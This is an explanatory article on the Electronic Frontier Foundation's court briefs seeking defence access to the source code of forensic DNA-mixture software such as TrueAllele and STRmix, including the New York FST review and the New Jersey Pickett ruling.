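# The Electronic Frontier Foundation and defendants' access to the source code of forensic DNA software

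## How DNA-mixture software produces evidence, and how EFF came to contest it

Probabilistic genotyping software uses a statistical model to assess whether a given person contributed to a DNA mixture. Prosecutors in the United States rely on it when a swab from a gun or a piece of clothing holds DNA from several people, or too little DNA for a human analyst to interpret. The two leading programs are TrueAllele, from the Pittsburgh company Cybergenetics, and STRmix. Their makers treat the source code, a program's human-readable instructions, as a trade secret. Since 2017 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group in San Francisco, has told courts that defendants must be able to inspect the code.

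The disputes are over whether the defence may see the code and, separately, whether the jury may hear the result. A judge can order disclosure and still admit the evidence. Judges in several states have admitted TrueAllele results without any outside inspection of the code.

### Why mixtures are hard to interpret

A forensic DNA profile covers a small number of places on the genome, called loci; current test kits cover 20 to 24 or more. At each locus a short sequence repeats, and the number of repeats varies from person to person. Each variant is called an allele. Everyone has two alleles per locus, one from each parent, which may be the same. The laboratory makes millions of copies of the DNA, sorts them by length and produces a chart of peaks. A peak's position identifies the allele, and its height roughly tracks the amount of DNA. A clean sample from one person shows one or two peaks at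 each locus, which an analyst can compare directly with a suspect's.

The comparison becomes ambiguous with as few as two people. Suppose a locus shows peaks at 12, 13 and 14 repeats. One person may have 12 and 13 while the other has 14 twice, or one may have 12 and 13 and the other 13 and 14. In all, six pairs of genotypes could produce these three peaks. More contributors mean more overlapping alleles and more possible combinations, and make it harder to tell how many contributors there were.

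The copying process introduces its own errors, as Butler, Iyer and colleagues (2024) explain in *DNA Mixture Interpretation*, a review for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's measurement agency. If someone left only a few cells, chance determines which of their alleles register, and an allele that was in the sample can be missing from the chart, which is called drop-out. Drop-in is the appearance of a stray allele that was not in the original sample. The copying can also slip and leave a small extra peak, known as stutter, typically one repeat shorter or longer than the true allele. Stutter can look exactly like an allele from someone who contributed very little DNA. In the example above, the peak at 12 might just be stutter from 13.

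These faults arise in the measurement, before any program analyzes the data. EFF's *Application of Electronic Frontier Foundation for Leave to File Brief*, from a California case in May 2021, carelessly describes drop-out as the rate at which the software ignores alleles. In drop-out, the alleles are already missing from the data, and the software's task is to allow for that loss.

Analysts used to interpret mixtures by either counting each peak or ignoring it. The combined probability of inclusion, a statistic common in the United States, gave the chance that a randomly chosen person would fit the mixture as a possible contributor. It assumes that all of each contributor's alleles appear on the chart, so it fails when drop-out is possible.

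Probabilistic genotyping replaces those decisions with weights. TrueAllele and STRmix are both "continuous" systems, which means they use the heights of the peaks as well as their positions. Roughly, such a program takes one possible set of allele pairs for the contributors, with an estimate of how much DNA each person left, and calculates how well that set would explain the chart, allowing for drop-out, drop-in and stutter. It repeats this for a very large number of sets, giving high weights to those that explain the peaks well and weights near zero to those that explain them poorly. It then compares the weighted list with the defendant's profile. Butler and colleagues conclude that these models use more of the information in a sample than the older methods and outperform them.

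The result still depends on choices people make. For example, the analyst has to tell the program how many contributors to assume. In the federal prosecution of Lafon Ellis in western Pennsylvania, a police laboratory could not determine whether his DNA was on a gun. According to EFF, Cybergenetics then ran the data through TrueAllele many times under different assumptions, including different numbers of contributors, and prosecutors relied on one run that assumed four people.

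### What the likelihood ratio means

The program's output is a likelihood ratio: how probable the DNA data are if the defendant contributed, divided by how probable they are if an unrelated person did instead. In symbols,

LR = Pr(E | H1, I) / Pr(E | H2, I)

Here E is the DNA data, H1 is the proposition that the defendant contributed, and H2 is the proposition that an unrelated person did so in his place. I stands for the background information and assumptions, and the vertical bar means "given".

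Suppose the peaks have a probability of 0.02 if the defendant and one unknown person left the DNA, and 0.00002 if two unknown people did. Dividing the first number by the second gives 1,000, so the peaks are 1,000 times more probable if the defendant contributed than if a stranger did. On the verbal scale that the US Department of Justice adopted in 2018, a ratio of 1,000 is "moderate support".

The probability that he contributed also depends on the other evidence in the case. By Bayes' theorem, the odds after the DNA evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. If the other evidence puts the odds that he contributed at 1 to 10,000, a likelihood ratio of 1,000 raises them to 1 to 10, a probability of about 9 per cent, so he is still probably not a contributor.

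By contrast, the sentence "it is 1,000 times more likely to be his DNA than a stranger's" means that the odds are 1,000 to 1, or a probability of 99.9 per cent, that the DNA is his. That would follow only if the odds had been even before anyone tested the swab. Statisticians call this mistake transposing the conditional; it is also known as the prosecutor's fallacy. Butler and colleagues use a standard example: a cow has four legs, but not every animal with four legs is a cow.

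The mistake is common in this litigation and in writing about it. The New Jersey Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the best-known ruling on access to TrueAllele's code, defines the ratio as the probability that a given individual contributed compared with the probability that someone else did. In a footnote, the judges went further and wrote that it compares "the probability of his guilt" with a presumption of innocence. A likelihood ratio does not measure guilt, since a person's DNA can reach an object without that person committing a crime or even touching the object. Techdirt's *EFF Tells Court Defendants Must Be Allowed To Examine The DNA Software* calls the output "the likelihood of a match". EFF's guide for general readers, *How Your DNA or Someone Else's Can Send You to Jail* (2021), repeats the prosecutors' usual wording, "X times more likely that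 defendant, rather than a random person, contributed", without correcting it.

Even lawyers who know about the fallacy can commit it. New York public defenders at the Legal Aid Society and two associations of defence lawyers, NACDL and NYSACDL, warned a federal appeals court about it in *Brief of Amici Curiae the Legal Aid Society* (2025). Two pages before the warning, they made the same error by describing the ratio as the relative probability of the competing propositions.

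Access to source code would not fix this error, which lies in how people put the ratio into words. The error also matters less as the ratio grows. With a ratio of one billion, prior odds of 1 to 10,000 become 100,000 to 1 in favour, so the loose wording is not very misleading, provided that the ratio is sound.

Whether a likelihood ratio is sound depends partly on the question the analyst asked. Butler and colleagues reproduce a textbook exercise in which the same data from two loci gave a ratio of 4,143 when the analyst assumed that the victim's DNA was in the mixture. Without that assumption the ratio was 2,895, and it fell to 1,144 after a correction for shared ancestry in the population. The ratio was 8 when the alternative source was the defendant's untested brother instead of a stranger. They conclude that no sample has a single true likelihood ratio.

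### The method, the source code and the program

"Access to the software" can mean access to the published method, the source code, or the executable. The published method is the statistical model as the developers describe it in articles and patents. The source code is what programmers wrote to carry out that model's calculations. The executable is the runnable program that a laboratory installs, encoded in ones and zeroes that a person cannot read.

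Someone who has only the method can judge whether the model makes sense, but can't tell whether the programmers implemented it correctly. Having the executable also lets them run samples through it and examine the results. In a 2018 article for The Champion, the magazine of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL), EFF called such testing limited but important, and listed source code review as a further level of evaluation. TrueAllele's code runs to about 170,000 lines. Mark Perlin, a co-founder of Cybergenetics, argued that defendants do not need the code, in part because he estimated that reading it at ten lines an hour would take about eight and a half years. However, software reviewers seldom read every line at an even pace.

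Cybergenetics maintains that it already gives defendants a good deal of access. It publishes its algorithms, lets the defence test the program free, and has made the source code available for free inspection under a protective order, a court order that lets one side see confidential material but forbids passing it on. In Pickett's case, the company first offered a private non-disclosure agreement that would let a defence expert read the code on a stand-alone computer, at a time and place the company chose, with a company representative present and a video camera running. The expert could take notes only by hand, had to surrender them afterwards, and faced an automatic $1,000,000 penalty for a breach. Cybergenetics later dropped some conditions, including the surrender of notes, but the two sides never agreed on terms.

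Defence experts have seen STRmix's code. An Illinois court ordered its makers to open it for independent review, and Pickett's lawyers used the protective order from that case as a model. STRmix (2021) disputes some of what the briefs in Pickett said about the program, so the briefs' accounts of what such reviews found should be read with caution.

### EFF's briefs

Before a jury hears contested scientific evidence, a judge may hold an admissibility hearing to decide whether it is reliable enough. Some state courts apply the Frye standard, from a 1923 case, which requires a method to be generally accepted in the relevant scientific field or fields. New Jersey's criminal courts still used it at the time of Pickett. Federal courts apply the Daubert standard, from a 1993 Supreme Court decision, under which the judge assesses a method's reliability by looking at testing, peer review, error rates,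 standards and acceptance. Bove (2026), in *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*, applied Daubert to TrueAllele for the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court.

A trade secret is confidential business information that gives its owner an advantage over competitors. The New Jersey judges accepted that TrueAllele's source code is a trade secret. That didn't rule out disclosure, because a court can order a trade secret disclosed and still protect it.

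EFF took part in these cases only by filing amicus briefs, which are written arguments from people or organisations that are not parties. It did not represent the defendants; a public defender, Tamar Lerer, argued Pickett's appeal. An amicus generally has to take the case as the parties present it, so the New Jersey judges declined to decide a broader argument from EFF's partner there, the state branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), that likelihood ratios should never go before a jury.

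| Case | Date of EFF's brief | Court | Software | Partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People v. Johnson | 13 September 2017 | California Court of Appeal, Fifth District | TrueAllele | None |
| United States v. Ellis | Mid-2020 (posted 5 August) | Federal district court, western Pennsylvania | TrueAllele | ACLU of Pennsylvania |
| State v. Pickett | Between July 2020 and January 2021 | New Jersey Appellate Division | TrueAllele | ACLU of New Jersey |
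| People v. Davis | 7 May 2021 | California Court of Appeal, Third District | STRmix | None |

The earliest of the four, EFF's *Amicus Curiae Brief of Electronic Frontier Foundation in Support of Defendant* (2017), concerned Billy Ray Johnson, whom TrueAllele had linked to a series of rapes. In the later cases, the software made a link that ordinary analysis had not. Police arrested Pickett after a fatal shooting in Jersey City. Traditional methods identified him as the main contributor to two samples from a ski mask, but only TrueAllele connected him to a revolver. Alvin Davis was in his seventies and had Parkinson's disease when someone murdered an elderly woman in her home. According to EFF, older software could not match him to the DNA on a shoelace that had probably been used to bind her, but STRmix did.

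EFF does not appear to have filed in another DNA-software case since the Davis brief, which was still the newest item on its topic page for probabilistic genotyping in April 2026. It has made the same demand in face-recognition cases. In 2022 it joined NACDL and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) in State v. Arteaga, and in 2025 the three groups submitted their *Proposed Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Privacy Information Center, Electronic Frontier Foundation* to the New Jersey Supreme Court in State v. Miles. Justice Fasciale, who had written the Pickett opinion, also wrote the court's 2026 decision in *State v. Tybear Miles*, and he took from Pickett the test for when a defendant may see a face-recognition program's source code.

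## EFF's argument that secret code denies a fair trial

EFF made its case most fully in two documents. In *Opening the Black Box*, the 2018 article in The Champion, LaCambra, Matthews and Walsh explained to defence lawyers what to ask for and why. The *Brief of Electronic Frontier Foundation and ACLU of Pennsylvania as Amici Curiae* put the argument to the federal judge in Lafon Ellis's case in July 2020. The argument has four premises: the accused may test the evidence, code can contain errors that validation studies miss, a trade secret cannot outweigh a person's liberty, and the public has its own right to see the code. If prosecutors will not produce the code, EFF wants the judge to exclude the DNA result.

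Cybergenetics has published TrueAllele's method but kept the code secret. EFF was therefore wrong to argue, at the start of its Ellis brief, that the software plainly could not be both widely understood and a trade secret. EFF has to show that knowing the method is not enough for a fair trial.

### Testing the evidence and questioning the expert

The Fifth Amendment guarantees due process in federal cases and the Fourteenth in state cases, and due process requires a fair trial. The Sixth Amendment's Confrontation Clause also gives the accused the right to confront the witnesses against them. EFF relied on two Supreme Court decisions that apply the clause to laboratory reports. In Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts (2009), the Court held that prosecutors could not prove what a seized drug was with only an analyst's sworn certificate. In Bullcoming v. New Mexico (2011), it held that the defendant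 had the right to question the analyst who had signed the report. EFF reasoned that a program's result needs the same scrutiny, and that the defence cannot scrutinise it without the code.

Prosecutors can answer that defendants already have what those decisions gave them, because an expert, sometimes Perlin himself, testifies and must answer questions about the method, the settings and the unreported runs. In both cases the Court required a person to appear but did not order anyone to open up an instrument for inspection.

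EFF replied that witnesses can reveal only what they know. A programmer who made a mistake without noticing will honestly deny it under oath. One of EFF's examples is an Irish hospital imaging system in which a misplaced "<" may have led to thousands of unnecessary procedures. EFF argued that questioning a program's makers or users would miss most errors of this kind.

That argument is persuasive about how errors come to light, but its legal support is weaker. EFF cited Pennsylvania v. Ritchie (1987) to show that courts order disclosure even of privileged material. In Ritchie, the Supreme Court told the trial judge to read a confidential child-welfare file and hand over anything material, but refused to let the defence lawyer search the file. Four justices added that the Confrontation Clause concerns questioning at trial, not disclosure beforehand. EFF also cited Rule 16, the federal disclosure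 rule, which covers items the government holds, but Cybergenetics gives crime laboratories only the executable, not the source code. Ellis's lawyers therefore had to subpoena the company, and the government was asking the judge to cancel the subpoena. EFF's due process argument is probably stronger.

EFF also objected to making defendants show that the code would help them before they have seen it. Its lawyers compared this to asking a mechanic to certify a car without looking under the bonnet. The practical difficulty is real, but the decisions they cited are about who must prove the elements of a crime, not what a defendant must show to obtain a document.

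EFF pointed out that even if a judge admits the result, the jury still has to decide how much weight to give it. The evidence scholar Edward Imwinkelried, quoted in *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*, thinks validation studies alone may be enough for the defence to attack that weight, depending on the number and quality of the studies and how closely their conditions match the case.

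### What a validation study can miss

In *Declaration of Dr. Mats Heimdahl and Dr. Jeanna Matthews* (2020), Ellis's experts argued that TrueAllele's validation studies test the statistical method but reveal very little about whether the programmers implemented it correctly. A crane that has lifted a heavy boat will lift a lighter one, but software that handles one input correctly may fail on another. They gave the example of a program that adds the whole numbers from 1 to n. It is right when n is 92,672 but wrong when n is 92,689, because the second total exceeds 4,294,967,295, the largest number the program can store. Tests that used only smaller values of n would miss the error.

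They also cited an average of six defects per thousand lines of code. At that rate, TrueAllele's 170,000 lines would contain about a thousand defects. The average comes from a 1999 encyclopedia and does not measure how many defects remain after testing, or how many would change a likelihood ratio.

### The review of New York's Forensic Statistical Tool

EFF's best evidence comes from New York City. The crime laboratory in the city's Office of Chief Medical Examiner developed the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) and used it in about 1,350 cases between 2011 and the start of 2017. For years the laboratory refused to let defence experts see the code, even under a protective order. In 2016 Valerie Caproni, a federal judge in Manhattan, ordered it to hand over the code in the case of Kevin Johnson. Police had found two guns in his ex-girlfriend's apartment, and FST had produced a ratio of 156 for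 one and 66 million for the other, according to ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab’s Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence*.

Nathaniel Adams, an engineer at a forensics consultancy in Ohio, read the code for Johnson's lawyers. He found a function that the laboratory had never disclosed, CheckFrequencyForRemoval. For each locus, it added up the frequencies of the alleles found in the evidence, separately for each of four reference populations. If the total reached 97 per cent in any one of them, the function deleted the locus from the calculation, and the laboratory's report didn't show the deletion. The alleles found at such a locus include nearly all those that people carry, so a match there is weak evidence against someone, but the absence of their alleles can be strong evidence in their favour.

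Deleting one locus can change the result a good deal, because FST multiplies the ratios from the separate loci. Suppose nine loci each give a ratio of 5, and a tenth gives 0.1, which favours the defendant. The combined ratio is 5⁹ × 0.1, or about 195,000. Without the tenth locus, it is about 1.95 million, ten times as much. If the function had deleted one of the other nine instead, the ratio would have fallen to about 39,000.

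Eugene Lien, a technical leader at the laboratory, said in an affidavit that soon after the laboratory began using FST in 2011, he and his colleagues found a problem in its mathematics, took it offline and had parts of it re-coded. They ran a "performance check" but not a second full validation, so the validation study that supported FST in court had tested a different version from the one the laboratory went on to use. They did not tell the state commission that had approved the program. Lien maintained that the change had not affected the method. Adams, Lorenz and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the Impact of Post-Validation Modifications to Forensic Statistical Tool (FST)*, reported that the performance check covered twelve samples, two of which lost a locus.

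In *The Right To Confront Your Accusers* (2019), Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues ran FST with the function on and off to measure its effect. Their team included Adams and staff from two New York public-defender offices. Of the 439 mixtures in the laboratory's own validation study, 104 lost at least one locus. The team compared 40 of those mixtures with 700 people who had not contributed to them, making 28,000 comparisons. Turning the function on moved five likelihood ratios from below 1 to above it, falsely implicating someone, and moved four the other way.

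Matthews and colleagues concluded that the function skewed results towards false inclusion, but the counts in their appendix add up to 23 false inclusions whether the function was on or off. The counts also don't support the earlier, stronger claim by LaCambra and colleagues that the function tended to overestimate "the likelihood of guilt". Matthews and colleagues found no evidence that the laboratory meant to disadvantage defendants.

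The episode still supports EFF's main point, since a defendant whose ratio rose because of the function had no way of finding out. An expert with only the executable could have run test mixtures through it, but would have had no earlier version to compare it with and no reason to suspect that one existed. LaCambra and colleagues advise defence lawyers to ask for a program's revision history, bug reports and test plans as well as its code. In New York, a complete revision history might have revealed the change even without the code.

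### The STRmix faults and how they came to light

EFF's account of STRmix is less reliable. LaCambra and colleagues wrote that independent researchers had analyzed the program and found errors that produced false results in 60 of 4,500 cases in Queensland, Australia, and EFF repeated the figure of 60 in the Ellis brief. According to STRmix, the laboratory's own analysts noticed the fault while using the program, and it changed the result in only some of the 60 cases. The laboratory issued new statements in 24 of them, all before the cases reached court. Some of the new statements gave the same ratio as the old ones because Australian laboratories report any ratio above 100 billion as 100 billion.

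In *A "Source" of Error* (2017), the STRmix developers Taylor, Bright and Buckleton wrote that it would be "nearly impossible" to find subtle errors by reading code. They had found every fault by comparing the program's output with a known control. By 2021 the number of known faults was 14. Users or developers had spotted three because a result looked odd, and had found the other eleven by calculating intermediate steps separately. Outsiders had inspected the code three times and missed existing faults.

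This is a serious objection to EFF's claim that code review is how errors come to light, but it does not show that validation is enough. In STRmix's *Summary of miscodes*, which listed fifteen faults by May 2024, the developers concede that the Queensland fault arose in circumstances they had thought unlikely and had not specifically tested. Another entry records an actual case of the overflow that Heimdahl and Matthews described. When the number of iterations passed 2,147,483,647, STRmix usually stopped with an error message, but occasionally finished and gave a wrong ratio, typically too low. The developers corrected this fault in one series of versions and accidentally reintroduced it in later ones.

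Most of the known effects were small. STRmix (2016) reported that a New Zealand institute had checked about 3,700 profiles for the Queensland problem and found seven that needed further review, none of which led to a new statement. The developers know of no false inclusion caused by the problem.

The two sides disagree less about access to source code than about how to find bugs. Taylor and colleagues agree that the code should be open to scrutiny under a confidentiality agreement. Adams, who has also inspected STRmix's code, testified in a Washington State case that he had learned important things from it that no other source could have taught him. Reading the code shows an expert what a program does and where to test it, but a separate calculation is better at catching mistakes. Finding and measuring the deletions in FST required both methods.

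EFF also argued that the code should be disclosed because different programs disagree so widely that their assumptions must be deciding the outcome. It cited Commonwealth v. Foley, a Pennsylvania murder case in which TrueAllele gave a figure of 189 billion and what EFF called a competitor gave 13,000. STRmix objected that the lower figure came from an older method, the combined probability of inclusion, not from a rival program. *DNA Mixture Deconvolution*, a review in the journal Genes, reports that STRmix and EuroForMix, an open-source program, generally agree on mixtures to within a factor of ten. Repeat runs of TrueAllele can differ by more than that. Heimdahl and Matthews cite one sample for which four runs gave ratios from 389 million to 17.8 billion. Programs like TrueAllele sample at random, so some variation between runs is normal and does not necessarily mean that the code is faulty.

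### Official calls for independent evaluation

In September 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of scientists advising the White House, called for independent evaluation of these programs. EFF and Ellis's experts quoted passages in which the council wanted evaluators to check "whether the software correctly implements the methods". The council said TrueAllele appeared reliable for three-person mixtures in which the minor contributor had left at least 20 per cent of the DNA, but it found little published evidence for more complex mixtures. Developers had carried out most of the studies, and the council wanted research groups with no stake in the outcome to take part.

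The makers have since tested harder samples. In *Internal validation of STRmix™*, Bright (2018) answered PCAST with data from several laboratories; the review in Genes gives the totals as 31 laboratories and 2,825 mixtures. In his January 2022 *Declaration of Mark W. Perlin*, Perlin lists a 2020 study of mixtures with up to ten contributors. These studies partly answer the complaint about complex mixtures, but not the one about independence, because Bright is a STRmix developer and Perlin's name is on much of the other research. Heimdahl and Matthews found it on seven of the nine peer-reviewed papers that prosecutors supplied in Ellis, and it is also on the 2026 casework study in Cybergenetics's list.

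Two government bodies have reviewed the field since PCAST. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, published a report in May 2020 on the algorithms that federal law enforcement uses, and EFF took part in its inquiry. In a 2021 draft review for NIST, Butler and colleagues found too little public data for outsiders to assess how reliable mixture interpretation was. The forensic scientist Kalafut (2022) objected that NIST had not defined a measure of reliability or set a threshold for it. He proposed checking whether STRmix gives similar ratios when analysts run one laboratory's data with another laboratory's settings. The data that NIST found lacking were test results, which source code would not provide.

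### Trade secrets and protective orders

Perlin makes the commercial case for keeping the code secret. Cybergenetics has spent millions of dollars over two decades on TrueAllele, its flagship product, and charges a base licence fee of $40,000. At least ten other groups have written similar software. Perlin argues that anyone with the code could copy the product, and that an expert who has read it could take that knowledge to a rival. Patents are expensive to enforce. He does not trust protective orders either, and cites civil cases, including Apple v. Samsung, in which they failed to protect secrets. He says that courts typically award only legal fees after a breach, when the secret is already out.

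EFF answered that companies in direct competition routinely disclose source code to each other's lawyers and experts. The federal court hearing Ellis's case had a model protective order for patent suits. A defence team does not sell DNA software, and a defendant has more to lose than a company with a patent claim. LaCambra and colleagues concluded that a protective order is the most a vendor may ask for. EFF added that a company selling software for use in prosecutions should expect demands to see how it works.

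In *Trade Secrecy and Innovation in Forensic Technology*, Siems, Strandburg and Vincent (2022) challenged the commercial argument for secrecy without relying on defendants' rights. They wrote that the law protects trade secrets to discourage industrial espionage, which a court order is not, and to stop competitors from copying an investment for free. Copying is also less of a threat in this market, because crime laboratories want software that judges have already admitted, and each ruling makes the next one easier to win. A newcomer could not overcome the first companies' lead simply by having the code. Secrecy can also make the products worse. The buyers are crime laboratories and police, who gain directly from solving cases and only indirectly from avoiding mistaken arrests.

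The risk of a leak is real, but Perlin's examples are better arguments for disclosing the code under strict terms than for withholding it. STRmix's makers offer defence teams the code under a non-disclosure agreement, and STRmix is still one of the two leading programs.

Legislation could remove the privilege in federal cases. Representative Mark Takano, a California Democrat, introduced the Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act in 2019 and again in April 2021. The 2019 bill would have stopped companies from using trade-secret privilege to keep evidence from defendants, and would have created standards for forensic algorithms. The 2021 bill would have ended the privilege for any relevant evidence in federal criminal cases and given defendants access to the source code. Neither bill became law, so judges still decide the question case by case.

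### The public's claim to the code

EFF's last premise is that the public has its own First Amendment right to attend criminal trials and see many of the records, whatever the defendant needs. Under the Supreme Court's test, the right covers types of proceedings and records that have historically been open, if openness helps the process work. EFF and the ACLU of Pennsylvania argued that the code behind important evidence qualifies once it enters the court record or the parties seriously litigate over it. A judge could then seal it only to protect a compelling interest, and only as far as necessary. The two groups expected outside experts to have the time and money that defence lawyers lack, and to catch errors that nobody could see from a single case.

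This goes further than the defendant's own claim. An expert who reads the code under a protective order can testify for Ellis, and that may be all a fair trial requires, but the order would stop the expert from warning the next defendant. EFF offers companies protective orders as a safeguard while arguing that such orders are constitutionally disfavoured. It reconciles these positions by saying that code should normally be published, that protective orders are only for very unusual circumstances, and that a judge may never keep the code from the defence. This position is consistent but gives companies little reassurance.

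The public's claim also depends on the defendant's claim succeeding first. EFF acknowledged that courts have held that the public's right of access may not cover the raw material that parties exchange before trial, so code that nobody uses in the litigation would stay private. EFF's closest analogy was a federal appeals court decision on executions in California. The judges held that the public may watch from the moment guards bring the prisoner into the chamber, because otherwise it would have to rely on prison officials' account of the preparations.

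FST's code became public after ProPublica asked Caproni to lift her protective order. The laboratory did not oppose the request, and she granted it in October 2017. ProPublica then posted the code online, and Matthews and colleagues tested that copy. The laboratory, a public body, had stopped using FST by then, so publication did it much less harm than Perlin fears for Cybergenetics.

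## State v. Pickett: what New Jersey's appeals court ordered

Just after 10 p.m. on 16 April 2017, two police officers in an unmarked vehicle in Jersey City saw two men walk up to a group on the street, raise handguns and fire. The shots killed Jimmy Gregory, 19, and wounded a ten-year-old girl sitting in a car. The officers chased the men, and police arrested Corey Pickett and Jonathan Ferrara within a few blocks. Both men pleaded not guilty, according to News 12's *Men accused in Jersey City double shooting that killed teen, injured girl* (2017).

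The prosecution therefore had evidence besides DNA. Police found the revolver and the ski mask, which had Pickett's DNA on it, along his route, and a .45 pistol along Ferrara's. Ordinary analysis could not produce usable results from the gun swabs, so prosecutors sent the data to Cybergenetics. In July 2018, TrueAllele linked Pickett to the revolver but did not link Ferrara to the pistol or any other item.

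No New Jersey court had yet ruled on TrueAllele, and prosecutors asked for a Frye hearing. Perlin testified for two days in April 2019. Before cross-examination began, Pickett's lawyer applied to withdraw and the public defender's office took over. The new lawyers asked for the source code and the records of how Cybergenetics had developed it.

### The quarrel over terms

In October 2019 the assistant prosecutor agreed with the trial judge that the State needed only conditions to protect Cybergenetics if the defense was given access to the code. He eventually conceded that nobody had independently examined the code. The judge then postponed argument at least seven times while the two sides tried to negotiate. By February 2020 the State had accepted a court order in place of the company's private agreement. It had also dropped its demands for inspection fees and for the company's lawyers to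 be present, but two disagreements remained.

The State still wanted the automatic $1 million penalty, even for negligent mishandling. It also wanted the defence to accept the jurisdiction of Pennsylvania's courts and carry $3 million of insurance. Nathaniel Adams, the engineer who had read FST's code and was now Pickett's expert, doubted that any expert would agree to such liability.

The other was about how to inspect the code, which is written in MATLAB, a programming language for numerical work. The State moved the supervised viewing to the prosecutor's office but still allowed only handwritten notes. Adams objected that he needed to compile and run the code, and to consult biologists and statisticians by email. The defence's draft order kept the code on a stand-alone computer from Cybergenetics but let the expert use software and take screenshots of relevant lines. It barred anyone with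 a commercial stake in a competing product, and made wilful breaches subject to civil and criminal sanctions.

Perlin estimated that the code would take eight and a half years to read. This helped the defence, because the New Jersey Appellate Division took the estimate as proof that looking at the code and taking notes by hand was not meaningful access.

The trial judge, Patrick Arre, denied the defence's request in June 2020, noting that the State was willing to let an expert view the code and take notes. Pickett appealed.

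### The holding and its four factors

On 3 February 2021 three appeal judges reversed Arre's order. They held that when the State uses an expert who relies on "novel probabilistic genotyping software", the defendant is entitled to the source code and supporting records, including test documents, bug reports and change logs, to challenge the software's reliability at a Frye hearing. The defendant must first show a "particularized need", and a protective order must cover the material.

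The party that wants secrecy has to show that the information is a trade secret or otherwise confidential, and the burden then shifts to the defendant to show need. A trial judge deciding whether the defendant has done so considers four factors:

1. whether there is a rational basis for ordering disclosure, including how far expert testimony supports it;
2. how specific the request is;
3. what means exist to protect the company's property, such as a protective order;
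4. anything else that is relevant and particular to the case.

In Ellis's case, EFF had objected to making defendants prove they need the code before they have seen it. The New Jersey judges kept that requirement, but Pickett met it without seeing the code. Adams had submitted a 24-page declaration explaining which records he needed and how defects could change a likelihood ratio.

That declaration distinguished the case from State v. Ghigliotty, a 2020 decision about BULLETTRAX, a new device for three-dimensional ballistics imaging. In Ghigliotty, the Appellate Division had set aside as premature an order to produce the device's algorithms, because nothing concrete in the record showed why the defence needed them. The Hudson County Prosecutor's Office argued that BULLETTRAX was wholly untested, whereas TrueAllele had a long record of validation. The appeal judges were more interested in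 the detailed evidence that Pickett's defence had provided and Ghigliotty's had not.

Most of the opinion concerns the first factor. In New Jersey a party can establish general acceptance through expert testimony, scientific and legal writings, or earlier judicial decisions. The judges found that much of the State's material in all three categories depended on Perlin. Cybergenetics, crime laboratories or both had conducted 36 validation studies since 2009. Seven appeared in peer-reviewed journals. Perlin was an author of six and was credited in the seventh for his guidance. None addressed whether the code correctly implemented the method, which PCAST had wanted independent evaluators to check. Upturn, a technology-policy group that filed its own amicus brief, added that the version of TrueAllele used in Pickett's case was newer than every study the State cited.

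The judges also discounted the crime laboratories' studies, because police agencies "share an interest in the continued viability of the program". They preferred an evaluation by an expert working for someone in the defendant's position. Such an expert also has an interest in the outcome, so the better reason for allowing the evaluation is that a defence expert, unlike the developer and its customers, has a motive to look for faults.

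Eighteen courts had already refused to order independent review of TrueAllele's code. The first appellate decision to admit the program, Commonwealth v. Foley in 2012, relied on two studies, both with Perlin as an author. Later courts cited Foley without looking further, and the New Jersey judges called the resulting authority a "house of cards". This was unfair to at least Nebraska's Supreme Court, which in State v. Simmer (2019) considered Adams's argument that nobody had validated TrueAllele as software and rejected it because it thought the validation studies were enough.

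The two courts differed over which scientific fields must accept TrueAllele. The New Jersey judges held that it belongs to computer science as well as forensic genetics, so acceptance among DNA analysts alone might not satisfy the Frye standard. The case for disclosure is much weaker if forensic genetics is the only relevant field.

The judges needed less argument to settle the other factors. They considered the defense's request specific enough, since it named the code of the version used in Pickett's case, the third-party software it depended on, and records of crashes and unexpected results. For safeguards, the judges pointed to a model order for patent cases in the federal court for northern California, which allows experts to print portions of source code and imposes no automatic damages. They left the details of Pickett's order to the trial judge but made clear that they thought the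 State's terms were too harsh.

Under the fourth factor, the judges reasoned that a likelihood ratio has no true value to check it against. They contrasted it with a breath test, which someone can compare with a blood sample. That is right for a single case, but tests on people known not to have contributed can still show whether a program's ratios are generally too high. For such people a correct ratio averages 1 over all possible results:

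Σ Pr(E | H2) × [Pr(E | H1) / Pr(E | H2)] = Σ Pr(E | H1) = 1

Since no ratio is negative, at most one in 1,000 tests of non-contributors should, in the long run, give a ratio of 1,000 or more. A program that exceeded that rate by a wide margin would be overstating its results. But checking a ratio in the trillions this way would take too many tests to be practical, and a program could pass and still fail on an unusual input. The judges were therefore right that testing has limits, though they overstated the point.

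### The breath-test precedent

Pickett's strongest precedent was State v. Chun (2008), in which the New Jersey Supreme Court had ordered Draeger, the maker of the Alcotest 7110 breath-testing machine, to disclose the machine's source code for independent review. The reviewers found significant errors. According to the state's association of criminal defence lawyers, two of the errors had affected how prosecutors used the results. The Supreme Court still allowed Alcotest evidence, subject to conditions.

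The appeal judges treated Chun's reasoning as binding, whereas the decisions from Pennsylvania, Nebraska and elsewhere were not. They read it as generally favoring disclosure when a defendant's rights conflict with a company's intellectual property. Chun also helps explain why the New Jersey court departed from so many others without evidence of a fault in TrueAllele. The judges expressly declined to infer one from the errors in other programs.

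### What EFF won and what the judges left open

The ruling was a victory on access to the code, and EFF called it an important one. The judges agreed with EFF and the ACLU of New Jersey that questioning Perlin and reading his studies could not replace independent analysis of the code. They did not decide whether TrueAllele was reliable. They told the trial judge to order disclosure and then finish the Frye hearing, after which a jury might still hear the TrueAllele result.

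The judges also left open whether using the program at trial without disclosing the code would violate Pickett's right to confront witnesses, saying they did not need to reach the issue before trial. The defence lawyers' association had argued that the source code was a testimonial statement. In People v. Wakefield (2019), a New York appeals court had treated TrueAllele's output as testimonial but held that the statement was Perlin's, and that the defence could question him.

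The judges left the ACLU's objection to likelihood ratios undecided, but they were sceptical of its claim that the ratios undermine the presumption of innocence. Courts in Wisconsin and Connecticut had excluded probabilities of paternity in sexual-assault cases because the calculation assumed intercourse between the defendant and the victim. The judges rightly distinguished those cases, writing that TrueAllele works from the sample data and makes no comparable assumption.

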